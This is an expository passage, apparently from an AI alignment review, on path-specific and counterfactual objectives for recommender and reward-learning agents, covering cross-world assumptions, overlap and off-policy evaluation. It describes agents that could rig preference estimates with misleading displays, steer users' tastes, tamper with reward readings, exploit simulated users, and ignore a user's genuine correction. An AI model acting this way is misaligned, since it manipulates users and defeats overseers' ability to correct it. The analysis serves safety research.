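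Farquhar and colleagues propose computing the objective in simulation, where the programmer decides how random numbers produce each user's behaviour. The program can then replay the same user, with the same random numbers, under both layouts. But one simulator could implement the same-topic model and another the swapped-topic model, and both would match the results of every real trial. So a simulator can predict experimental results perfectly and still give the wrong path-specific score.

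The counterfactual reward function raises the same difficulty. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to estimate this function if it results from "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" that work the same way in both worlds. Their grid of rocks and diamonds meets this condition because the user always makes the same correction. But real feedback depends on mood, attention and other things that nobody records. If an agent can learn only how often each kind of feedback follows each kind of action, it faces the same problem as the designers in the layout example. The condition is sufficient only if the agent can also learn how the unrecorded influences would affect the same person's feedback in both worlds.

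### Objections to cross-world assumptions

The main objection to cross-world assumptions is that no experiment could refute them. Robins and Richardson describe critics in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper who consider a theory with such untestable predictions unscientific. Robins and Richardson also construct a case in which a model with independent noise terms correctly predicts every experiment on its variables but gives the wrong value for a cross-world effect, so those experiments could never reveal the mistake.

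Robins and Richardson also point out that many experiments that are possible in principle are infeasible or unethical, and that the experiments researchers do run depend on untestable assumptions too. The line between testable and untestable claims is therefore less sharp than the critics suggest. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a field roughly divided into sceptics and advocates. The sceptics' point matters in practice for an AI objective, because an agent will act on the untestable number and its designers will have no experiment to correct it with.

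Background knowledge is also a poor guide to whether the assumptions hold. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of how knee replacement improves older people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. A gene slows the walking of people who don't have the operation, but has no effect on an artificial knee. In people who do have the operation, the same gene causes worse scarring, which lowers their quality of life. Within either group, the gene affects walking speed or quality of life but never both, so it does not distort ordinary comparisons. But it connects a person's walking speed without the operation to their quality of life with it, which breaks cross-world independence.

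A recommender could have the same problem. Suppose that restless users drift towards new interests under the baseline, and that restlessness affects clicks only under the agent's new feed. Data from either feed alone would not reveal the problem. This failure can occur without a recanting witness, so it can also affect one-step objectives. Avin and colleagues' guarantee for such objectives assumes that each noise term affects only one variable, but restlessness affects two.

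Sceptics prefer to replace the cross-world question with one about an action someone could carry out. Robins and Richardson use the example of smoking, which may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. If nicotine is the only component that raises blood pressure, and it affects the heart in no other way, then nicotine-free cigarettes would show the effect of smoking with blood pressure held at a non-smoker's level. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis (2020)* generalises this idea into a framework whose claims future trials can test. A recommender's designers could likewise try a feed that keeps an improved ranking but drops the alarming headlines, if they believed only the headlines changed people's tastes.

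The same paper proves that this approach and the cross-world approach stay closely linked except when there is a recanting witness. In that case, a trial of the altered action might measure a different effect from the one the path-specific objective uses. The designers could still decide that the effect measured in the trial is the better one to use, but that would change the objective.

### This user or users like them

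"The person under the baseline" can refer to two different predictions. One is about this particular user, with the same unrecorded influences that shape their real session. The other is a forecast for people who look the same to the designers at the moment the agent acts. With a perfect forecast of the second kind, the designers might know that half of such people would come to prefer sport, but not which half this user belongs to.

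Farquhar and colleagues define their objective for an individual, since both passes of the calculation use the same noise. But for a policy baseline, their practical recipe draws the delicate state from its distribution under that policy, given only the current state. The draw doesn't use the noise from the user's real session, so the recipe computes a forecast for similar people. The counterfactual reward function is also defined for an individual, by the feedback that this person would have given, but an agent that has learned only how often people give each kind of feedback can predict no more than a typical response.

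Researchers in other fields make this substitution on purpose when they define *interventional effects*, which replace the value the individual would have had with an independent draw from the baseline distribution. Nabi and Benkeser explain that such effects need no cross-world assumption. In the layout example, each user gets a preference drawn at random from those that people form under the old layout. The score is 0.5 in both the same-topic and swapped-topic models, and experiments can in principle confirm it. The draw doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the agent still has no incentive to control the user's preferences.

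The substitution does not recover the individual value, which is not 0.5 in either model. Scoring with random draws can pair a user's session with a preference that the same user would never have formed. Nabi and Benkeser also object that these effects need not describe how an action works, and that few people would ever carry out the random assignment that defines them. For a recommender, the gap between the substitute and the individual value matters most when people who look alike to the designers would react differently. The gap shrinks as the recorded state captures more of what distinguishes these people, and it disappears if no relevant randomness remains.

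Freezing tastes at their value just before the agent acts avoids the cross-world problem, since that value is the same whatever the agent does next. The designers then don't need to know which future taste belongs to which user, but they still have to measure the present taste accurately and accept it as the right comparison.

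## Predictions about combinations that never occur in the data

Freezing a user's tastes just before the agent acts fixes which tastes the objective uses, but the human model must still combine those tastes with everything else the agent's action changes. It therefore has to make predictions about a person who has been through the agent's session and kept their old tastes, and the data may contain nobody like that. Designers can sometimes create this combination in an experiment, although no experiment can reveal the cross-world pairings, but a model that has only ordinary logs has to extrapolate.

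### A new skill with an old ranking

In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman illustrate the problem with a mobile game that earns money when players buy items. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys it. To remove the incentive to manipulate players this way, the designers score each match by what the player would buy if they still had their original ranking of the items, everything else being equal.

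Armstrong and Gorman compare the phrase "everything else being equal" to a partial derivative, which has a definite meaning only once we know which other variables stay fixed. A match changes both the player's ranking of items, $R$, and their knowledge of how to play, $K$. The objective depends on what the player would buy with the knowledge they have after the match and the ranking they had before it.

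This works in the first version of the example. The game sells a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Whichever sword the opponent carries, the player learns that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same. Players who lost to the longsword have this knowledge and the old ranking, so the data include the combination the objective requires. These players buy the cheaper sword, and the agent gains nothing by showing the expensive one.

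The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Players handle a mace differently, so someone who loses to one also starts to learn how to use it. Everyone in the data who has learned about maces now overrates them, while those who have learned about longswords have all kept the old ranking, so the agent never sees a player with mace skills and the old ranking. It could attribute the mace purchases to either the changed ranking or the new skill, because both explanations fit every real player.

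As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 20. Let $R$ be 0 for the old ranking and 1 for the new one, and let $K$ be 0 for sword skills and 1 for mace skills. Every model of the form

$$P = 5 + 15\,\big(wR + (1-w)K\big), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

predicts the spending $P$ of the real players perfectly, because $R$ and $K$ are always equal. For the unseen player with $R = 0$ and $K = 1$, the prediction is $5 + 15(1-w)$:

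| Weight on the ranking, $w$ | Predicted spending with mace skills and the old ranking | Opponent the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | Mace |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | Mace |
| 0 | 20 | Mace |

A match against the longsword scores 5 in every row, so the agent chooses the mace unless $w$ is exactly 1. If $w$ is 1, the two matches tie, so the objective still doesn't favor the longsword.

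The value of $w$ depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Putting all 15 units on one variable gives a penalty of $15^2 = 225$, while splitting them equally gives $7.5^2 + 7.5^2 = 112.5$. Ridge regression therefore splits them and predicts about 12.5. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 15 for every model in the table, so its penalty does not favour any of them.

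Measurement error makes this problem worse. A game can record exactly which weapon a player has practised with, but its designers have to infer the ranking from surveys or behaviour. If $R$ is recorded with any noise and $K$ with none, ordinary least squares puts all the weight on $K$, because $K$ alone fits the purchases perfectly and any weight on $R$ would add error. The model then predicts 20 for the unseen player, even if the ranking causes every purchase. Tastes and beliefs are usually harder to record than what someone has seen or done, so this bias will often favour the variables the designers left free.

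A value of $w$ below 1 could also be correct. Perhaps a player who has learned to use a mace would want one without overrating it. The agent's choice would then maximise the objective as the designers defined it, with no estimation error. The designers can't tell from the logs whether the prediction is wrong or is accurate but has an unwelcome side effect.

### Mutual information

Armstrong and Gorman trace the difficulty to *mutual information* between the variable that the objective holds fixed and the variables that it leaves free. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

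$$I(R;K) = \sum_{r,k} p(r,k)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r,k)}{p(r)\,p(k)}.$$

In the version with two swords, $K$ never varies, so the mutual information is zero. In the version with the mace, the mutual information is 1 bit if half of the players face each weapon, which is the maximum for two yes-or-no variables. Armstrong and Gorman expect that mutual information will generally undermine objectives of this kind. They argue that even with $R$ back in the data, manipulative actions will usually stay correlated with high predicted purchases through $K$, although the correlation may weaken.

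But mutual information alone doesn't show that a prediction is impossible. If 10 per cent of the players in each group had the ranking typical of the other group, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, but 500 of every 10,000 players would combine mace skills with the old ranking, so the designers could estimate what those players buy. The estimate depends on whether the combination itself occurs. If everyone who lost to the mace overrated it, and some players who lost to the longsword also overrated the mace, the mutual information would be below 1 bit but the combination would still be missing.

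Designers might also be able to get the missing data with an experiment. They could offer a practice mode that teaches players to use the mace without a humiliating defeat, and record what those players buy. An advertisement that changes the ranking without teaching the skill would also help if the ranking and the skill add their effects on spending. Players who saw it would spend $5 + 15w$, so designers could calculate $w$. If the ranking and the skill instead affect purchases only in combination, designers would learn nothing from the advertisement about players who have the skill alone.

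### When a few unusual people stand in for everyone

Given enough data, a few real players may match the rare combination, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players may be odd. They imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are. Losing to the mace doesn't change the artist's ranking, but the artist buys the mace anyway because it looks good. The agent would then choose opponents for all its players based on what this artist did.

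Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 players lose to the mace and 50 of them keep their old ranking. Forty of the 50 are artists who buy the mace for 20, and the other ten buy the longsword for 5. Their average spending is 17, so the agent matches everyone with opponents who carry maces. Each of the 50 represents 100 players, most of whom would have bought the longsword if their ranking had not changed. Collecting ten times as much data would also add ten times as many artists, so the average would stay at 17.

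The error comes from comparing different people, when the objective is defined by changing only an ordinary player's ranking. The estimate is based on players whose ranking did not change, and these are disproportionately people who don't care about rankings. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the agent's behaviour could become unpredictable, with results anywhere from surprisingly sensible to completely crazy.

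Armstrong's follow-up, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021), explains that the earlier argument assumed an "evidential" counterfactual, which treats the changed value as something the agent has observed. To compare this with the alternatives, the paper describes a murder trial in which the judge tells a juror to assume that the accused took no part in a brawl. The juror has seen the accused's gang tattoo and knows that the whole gang took part. A juror who reasons evidentially has to explain the tattoo some other way, perhaps by supposing that a mad tattooist marks people in their sleep. If things that strange are happening, the accused may well be innocent of the murder too, which is not what the judge meant.

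A "causal" counterfactual sets the value directly and ignores its usual causes. The tattoo then needs no strange explanation, but a journalist's testimony about the brawl still does, so the juror may infer a conspiracy. The result also depends on which way the arrows in the causal diagram point. Armstrong's third option is the closest world in which the brawl did not involve the accused, even if some of the juror's own observations have to change. This avoids the conspiracy but requires a measure of distance between worlds. A fourth option, for someone who knows too much about the brawl to imagine that world, is to reason as a less informed juror would.

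The game's designers can't tell from the data whether a player who never came to overrate the mace would still have learned to use it. Under the closest-world approach, they would have to decide this themselves.

### An incentive or a side effect

Tom Everitt, who helped develop the theory of control incentives, agreed with Armstrong and Gorman that an agent without a control incentive on a variable can still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. Everitt and colleagues renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish such side effects from the agent's instrumental goals.

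The distinction holds in the game. With $w = 0.5$, the agent expects 12.5 from a match against the mace and would expect the same if the defeat did not change the player's ranking. If the company gave the agent an advertisement that changed players' rankings but taught them nothing, the agent would have no incentive to use it. An agent that maximised real purchases would use the advertisement as soon as it learned that the advertisement worked.

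Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. With $w = 0$, it scores the two matches 20 and 5, as a purchase-maximiser would. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here. Armstrong and Everitt agree about what the agent would do, but a guarantee about its goals does little to help a player if it makes the same choices as a purchase-maximiser.

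Farquhar and colleagues connect the argument to their requirement that the delicate state be stable against influence from an agent with no motive to change it. They accept that such an agent might still systematically influence the delicate state when that state shares information with the utility, and they leave these "incentivized side-effects" to future work. The requirement offers little reassurance in the game, because a single ordinary match is enough to change the player's ranking.

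Other definitions include side effects. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds *impact incentives*, which cover both instrumental control and predictable side effects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also includes accidental side effects in its definition of an incentive to influence someone, and questions the assumption that they are generally less harmful than influence the agent seeks. The agent that chooses the mace fails by these broader definitions, whatever the diagram shows about its instrumental goals.

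### Holding more variables at the baseline

Koen Holtman proposed a different repair, holding the player's knowledge at the baseline as well. This fits the approach in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), where an agent plans in a model that deliberately differs from the real world and then carries out the chosen action in the real one. If the baseline is a match against the longsword, both $R$ and $K$ are 0 in the agent's planning model, so every value of $w$ gives a prediction of 5 for either opponent. The objective no longer depends on the missing combination, and the agent has no reason to prefer the mace.

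The drawback of holding $K$ at the baseline is that the agent gets no credit for anything it teaches. Suppose a third opponent could show the player how to use a bow that costs 12 and that the player would be glad to own. That match would also score 5. Holtman acknowledges that the more variables designers hold fixed, the less the agent can increase purchases. If that is what they want, he suggests, choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome.

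Holding $R$ and $K$ fixed also leaves other ways for a match to affect purchases. Holtman points out that an opponent could steal all the player's possessions, forcing them to buy replacements. That raises purchases without changing the player's ranking or skills, so the agent would still favour that opponent. Designers have to name every variable through which a match might affect purchases and decide which effects should count.

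Armstrong has suggested avoiding that list by using a different kind of counterfactual, in which the agent acts as if a future random event will have a fixed outcome. Such an event is independent of everything the agent does now, so it shares no information with the other variables. A player's ranking isn't such an event, because the match changes it.

### Overlap over many steps

The missing player is a failure of *overlap*, the condition that the data contain cases like those about which the model must make predictions. Let $z$ be the tastes that the objective holds fixed and $x$ everything else the person goes through. Overlap requires that

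$$p_{\text{objective}}(z, x) > 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p_{\text{data}}(z, x) > 0.$$

In the game, half of the players have the old ranking and half have mace skills, so each value is common. But no player has both, so checking one variable at a time would not reveal the gap.

Such gaps multiply over time. If a recommender picks one of ten items at random at each of ten steps, any particular sequence has a probability of $10^{-10}$. A billion recorded sessions would contain it 0.1 times on average, so designers who want to know how people respond to that sequence will probably find nobody who saw it.

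*Off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well one policy would do from data recorded under another, has to deal with the same arithmetic. Inverse propensity weighting gives each recorded session the weight

$$\rho_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. If $\pi_e$ always shows the chosen sequence, a matching session gets a weight of ten billion and every other session gets zero. Each extra step makes matches ten times rarer and multiplies the variance of the estimate by about ten. Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this "curse of horizon" in medicine, where doctors want to predict how a particular patient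 would respond to a long schedule of doses.

The problem is much smaller for new policies that resemble the old one. If the old recommender chose the same item as the new one 90 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of ten-step sessions would match the new one's choices at every step. For this reason, a recent line of work that includes *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) considers only policies "adjacent" to the status quo.

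The other way to break the curse is to assume a *Markov* state, a summary of the present that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Designers then don't need anyone who saw the whole sequence. They can piece together its value from single steps, using the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\,\big],$$

in which the value of showing item $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the item that the policy under evaluation would show there. With ten items and 50 possible states, there are only 500 pairs to learn about. A million ten-step sessions would provide 20,000 examples of each on average.

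For a person, the Markov state has to include tastes, moods and beliefs that no one observes directly. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* notes that without a fully observed Markov state, the variance of general methods grows exponentially with the number of steps, even for "doubly robust" methods, which combine two models so that an error in one need not bias the result. Javurek and colleagues point out that one can always add a person's history to the state. But a state that records all ten items someone has seen has ten billion possible values, which brings back the original problem.

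According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), assumptions about structure can reduce the growth in the best achievable variance from exponential to polynomial, but only if they are scientifically credible. A designer who assumes that the last three items contain everything relevant about a user's past will get precise estimates even if the assumption is false.

### Why randomising each step is not enough

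Randomising every recommendation in an experiment ensures that each item appears in each situation the experiment reaches, but not that the data cover the states people would reach after prolonged use of the new policy. Van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, call coverage of those states *intertemporal overlap*.

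Suppose that people devoted to a single topic account for 0.1 per cent of visits in a short randomised trial, but would account for 60 per cent after a year with a new recommender. Each of their trial visits must then be given a weight of 600. If outcomes are equally variable in every state, the variance is about 360 times what it would be with perfect coverage, so 10,000 visits provide about as much information as 28.

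Van der Laan and colleagues also show that knowing half of the system doesn't remove the problem. Even if the designers knew exactly how often users with any given tastes click on each post, their estimate would still depend on how well the data cover the way tastes change, and the same would be true the other way round. To reduce this dependence, they need an assumption about the two parts together, such as that the long-run values under the old and new recommenders differ in a simple way. The estimate can then rely mostly on data from the old system.

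Companies often use *surrogates* instead, such as a month's viewing time as a stand-in for whether someone will still subscribe after a year. This works only if the entire long-term effect passes through the surrogate. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that this condition can fail when effects accumulate, for example with a recommendation algorithm that runs continuously.

In ordinary off-policy evaluation, designers can fill a gap in the data by running the new policy and watching what happens. This works poorly for a path-specific objective, which requires data on people whose tastes have not changed, because running the policy mostly produces people whose tastes have. If each influential post leaves 80 per cent of people unchanged, and the chances are independent, only 11 per cent are unchanged after ten posts. If some people are more stubborn than others, those who remain unchanged will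 be mostly the stubborn ones. Coverage is therefore worst for the posts that influence people most, where the objective depends most on an accurate prediction.

### Detecting extrapolation and being cautious

Designers can look for gaps by estimating how often each required combination occurs in the data. They can also calculate an *effective sample size* from the weights $\rho_i$ that each recorded case receives:

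$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single case dominates. It gives the 28 visits in the trial above. But it would not have revealed the problem with the artists, because 50 equally weighted players count as 50, however unusual they are. It can also mislead when a required combination is absent from the data, because missing cases have no weights to include in the calculation.

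Designers can also train several models and check whether their predictions differ. In the game, the predictions in the table range from 5 to 20 for the unseen player, which is a clear warning. But if the designers fit ridge regression to many random subsets of the data, every fit will predict about 12.5 because they all use the same method. The check is informative only if it includes models that explain the same data in different ways.

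Designers who find a gap can discard the unsupported cases or limit the largest weights. *DOLCE* (2025), which concerns off-policy evaluation when overlap fails, notes that these remedies stabilise the estimate but typically change the population it describes. They suit only an analyst who will accept an average over well-covered cases. For the uncovered cases, *DOLCE* describes the bias as irreducible because the data contain no information about the rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues similarly allow designers to estimate the closest approximation within a chosen family of models. This approximation is still well defined when the family is wrong, but it may then differ from the value the designers wanted.

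A more cautious agent could score each action by the lowest prediction among all the models that fit the data. The match against the mace would then score 5, the same as the longsword, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the baseline would choose the longsword. The agent would still choose the opponent with the bow if the designers left $K$ free and good data supported the score of 12. The caution has to apply to the whole combination of a mace match and an unchanged ranking. Mace matches are common in the logs, so a test that only checked whether the agent had seen them before would raise no concern, even though the agent has never seen one that left the ranking unchanged.

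This caution also makes the agent slow to try anything new. A new item has no data, so it gets a low score and never appears, and the agent never collects the data that could raise its score. Using the lowest prediction protects the designers only from overestimating purchases. If an experiment with the practice mode established that $w$ is 0.5, the cautious score for the mace would rise to 12.5, and the agent would choose the opponent who makes the player overrate the mace.

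## How the agent can influence the prediction

Caution about unfamiliar combinations does not help if the agent can change the prediction itself. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive to control the person only if the value substituted for the delicate state does not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's action.

The agent cannot change the counterfactual human, the user as they would have been if the agent had done nothing. But the designers have to estimate what that person would have liked, and they often use clicks that the real user makes after the agent has acted. An agent that influences those clicks can influence the estimate.

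### From the agent's posts to its own score

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how a user's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had served the user from the start. Earlier recommenders may have shifted the user's current preferences, so the researchers use one neural network to infer the initial preferences from later posts and clicks. They use another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a safe policy, which here shows random content.

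Both networks then help to train a new recommender. At each step of a simulated session, the procedure uses the posts and clicks so far to estimate the user's initial preferences. It rewards the recommender partly for posts that suit those preferences, and partly for posts that suit the preferences the user would have formed under the safe policy. The recommender in training chose the posts, so its actions affect its own reward through the estimate:

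$$\text{posts} \;\to\; \text{clicks} \;\to\; \text{estimate of original tastes} \;\to\; \text{reward}.$$

The posts also affect the clicks by a longer path, through the user's *current* tastes. If a user has come to love pandas during the session, their clicks may look like those of someone who always loved pandas. A network that doesn't distinguish the two cases will raise its estimate of the original taste, and the recommender will get more reward for showing pandas, which gives it an incentive to change the user's tastes.

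The diagram shows that such steering is possible, but not that the trained recommenders did it. Carroll and colleagues also reward engagement under the user's current preferences, so they were not trying to remove every incentive to change those preferences. In their experiments, the network could predict preferences under the random recommender without simulating each choice, because that recommender offers the same mix whatever the user does.

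Later clicks are also useful evidence, since a long session can reveal much more about where a person started than a single click does. The networks receive the posts as well as the clicks, so they could in principle learn to discount a click that almost anyone would have made. Whether the agent can benefit from the path depends on how well the networks do this.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

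Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's experience is merely evidence about those facts. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, $h$ the history of actions and observations, and $\eta$ a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments. The process is uninfluenceable if, for some such rule,

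$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu, \eta)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions determine what evidence it sees, but they do not change which reward function goes with which environment.

A process has the weaker property of *unriggability* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent can expect to learn something, but not to push the result in a direction it has chosen.

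A correct Bayesian estimate of a past fact has this property. Let $F$ be the event that the user was originally a fan of some topic, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. The average of the estimate over everything that might happen is

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, P(F \mid h, \pi) \;=\; \sum_h P(F, h \mid \pi) \;=\; P(F).$$

The last step holds because the user's original taste came before the policy and does not depend on it. If some click histories raise the estimate, others must lower it by enough to balance them.

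Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss determines its colour, and its reward function rewards a win by that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. A recommender could similarly make fans look like non-fans, and vice versa, without changing the average estimate.

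Riggable processes are worse because the agent may accept a loss under every reward function it might learn in order to end up with the one that is easiest to satisfy. A child does something similar by going out of their way to ask the parent whose advice will be more convenient.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain how a counterfactual can stop an agent from choosing its own reward function. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched it on, because its own message is no evidence of that. But this works only if the agent's estimate treats the message as uninformative. If the estimator takes whatever is in the envelope as a good guide to what would have been there, the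 agent can still gain by forging the message.

### A display that misleads the estimator

An invented example shows how a mistaken model of clicks lets an agent rig an estimate. Suppose half of all users were originally fans of a topic. The agent can show a leading display, such as a headline that hides the article's subject. This display draws clicks from 90 per cent of fans and 60 per cent of everyone else. The human model is right about fans but assumes only 20 per cent of the others click, perhaps because that is how often they click ordinary posts on the topic.

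| Human model | Estimate after a click | Estimate after no click | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (90% and 60%) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mistaken (90% and 20%) | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Since 75 per cent of users actually click, the mistaken model's average is $0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.11$, or about 0.64. The display has raised the estimated share of original fans by 14 percentage points, although the actual share has not changed. If the agent shows each user ten such displays, and each click is independent given the user's type, the mistaken model's average rises to about 0.78, while the correct model's average stays at 0.50.

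An agent that plans with the same mistaken model does not foresee this, because it expects 55 per cent of users to click, which would make the average estimate exactly 0.50. The agent discovers the gain only if it learns by trial and error or predicts clicks better than the human model does. So for a given human model, making the agent more capable can make steering more likely.

Whether designers interpret a click as evidence of an old taste or as the result of manipulation depends on what they assume about people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) represents a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. Designers who know the planner can recognise manipulation when a person's behaviour stops serving that person's reward function, but if they assume the wrong planner, they may take the manipulated behaviour as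 evidence of what the person wanted all along.

Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that learn the user's intended reward function directly from feedback. Nobody observes that function, so designers have to specify how feedback depends on it. They often assume that users are roughly rational, but this assumption describes feedback poorly if the agent has tampered with it.

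### An incentive to find out more

Even with a perfect estimator, the agent still has a reason to influence the user. Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal an agent with a counterfactual reward function can have for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The result assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, carries no information about how the world will change, and scores only states of the world.

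This incentive is often welcome, since an agent that asks what the user wants will serve them better. But Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more. The objective does not penalize unpleasant questions that produce useful answers.

The leading display can separate the value of information from the gain from steering. Suppose the agent then chooses between an article on the topic, which scores 1 if the user was originally a fan and 0 otherwise, and a neutral article, which always scores 0.5. Without the display, both articles have an expected score of 0.5. With it, the agent can show the topic article to users who click and the neutral article to the rest.

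| Human model and agent | Gain the agent computes | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Mistaken model, agent plans with it | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Mistaken model, agent has learned the real click rate | 0.239 | 0.075 |

The correct model gives the display a small value because a click is weak evidence. An agent that plans with the mistaken model overrates that evidence, and an agent that knows the real click rate also gains from the inflated average. If the display took a slot that would otherwise earn 0.1, only the agent with the correct model would leave it out.

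Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may also disregard a genuine correction to its reward function if the user would not have made that correction under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to stand still, and the user notices that the agent is being rewarded for the wrong thing only after it starts hauling rocks. If the agent had stood still, the user would not have noticed the mistake or corrected it. The agent can predict this, so it ignores the correction and keeps hauling rocks.

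As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans with its current learning process and ignores the possibility that someone will replace that process. Such an agent has no reason to prevent the replacement, so if the counterfactual estimate causes trouble, the designers can switch to a process that returns the current reward function.

### Retraining on data the agent has shaped

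Designers who fix the human model during each session may still refit it between sessions, and the agent's posts then affect later scores through the new model. With the leading display, refitting can make the problem worse by hiding the model's error. The mistaken model predicts that 55 per cent of users will click, but the logs show 75 per cent. If the designers keep the assumed click rates and re-estimate only the share of fans, the model fits the logs best when 79 per cent of users were originally fans. Its prediction now matches the overall click rate, so the designers no longer see the discrepancy that might have alerted them.

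An agent that cares only about the current session has no incentive to influence the next model. Its posts still bias that model, and the designers may select for recommenders that benefit from the bias. If they periodically copy the highest-scoring recommenders, they will favour those whose past posts made their users easier to score well on, even though no recommender planned it.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world to study problems of this sort. They argue that agents can influence any feedback mechanism because it is part of the same world they are. In their simulation, a reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block corrupts the reading only until the system next writes a value. Moving the other block, the reference point, corrupts every later reading too. A misleading click resembles the temporary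 corruption if it affects only one session's estimate, and the permanent corruption if it enters the training data.

Designers usually want to be able to correct a model that turns out to be wrong, but allowing corrections also gives the agent a way to influence the model. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to define much of the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking the user a question.

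### Agents that exploit simulated users

Developers now often train conversational agents against language models that simulate the user. Studies of this practice show what can happen when an agent optimises against an imperfect model of a human, although they do not use path-specific objectives.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained a small language model to help a simulated user edit documents. They scored the final text by its overlap with a target text. The model scored 32.2 before training. It scored 26.1 after training with an ordinary language model as the user, and 34.6 after training with a simulator that they had first trained on example conversations and then frozen. They found that ordinary simulators tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and argue that agents learn to exploit this.

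The harm depended on the task. In maths tutoring, training with the ordinary simulator still raised accuracy from 82.3 to 89.3 per cent, and the calibrated one raised it to 91.5. The experiment shows that calibrating a simulator can improve an agent, but not that the simulator matched human behaviour, because a larger language model played the user in the example conversations.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between an agent's expected total reward with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, and with simulated ones, $J_{\text{sim}}$. If $\delta_i$ is the simulator's error at turn $i$ of a conversation with $H$ turns, and no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then

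$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

An early error counts for more because it affects every later turn. With the same error at each turn, the bound for a ten-turn conversation is 55 times the bound for a single turn. The errors $\delta_i$ are averages over the conversations that the trained agent would have with real users. A simulator that does well on old logs can still have large errors on these conversations, because training may lead the agent toward conversations that the simulator gets wrong.

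*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar failure in customer-service agents. It compares an agent trained with a simulated user whose wording varied little and an agent trained with a simulated user whose wording varied much more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate benchmark. The reward came from checking a database at the end of the task, so the agent could not raise it just by pleasing the simulated user. But it could learn phrases that drew extra hints from the particular model playing that user.

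A more capable language model does not necessarily model humans better. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulators with real people on 165 retail and airline tasks. Some of the models most heavily trained as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the least realistic, because real customers are less agreeable than a helpful assistant. A much smaller model trained to imitate human behaviour came close to matching real users' reactions.

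Some developers try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes Echo-N1, a 2025 system whose reward models write out their reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, recommends testing the simulators themselves, including with probes for particular behaviours. For a path-specific objective, the most useful probes would be posts that the agent has a reason to find, like the leading display.

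### Closing the path

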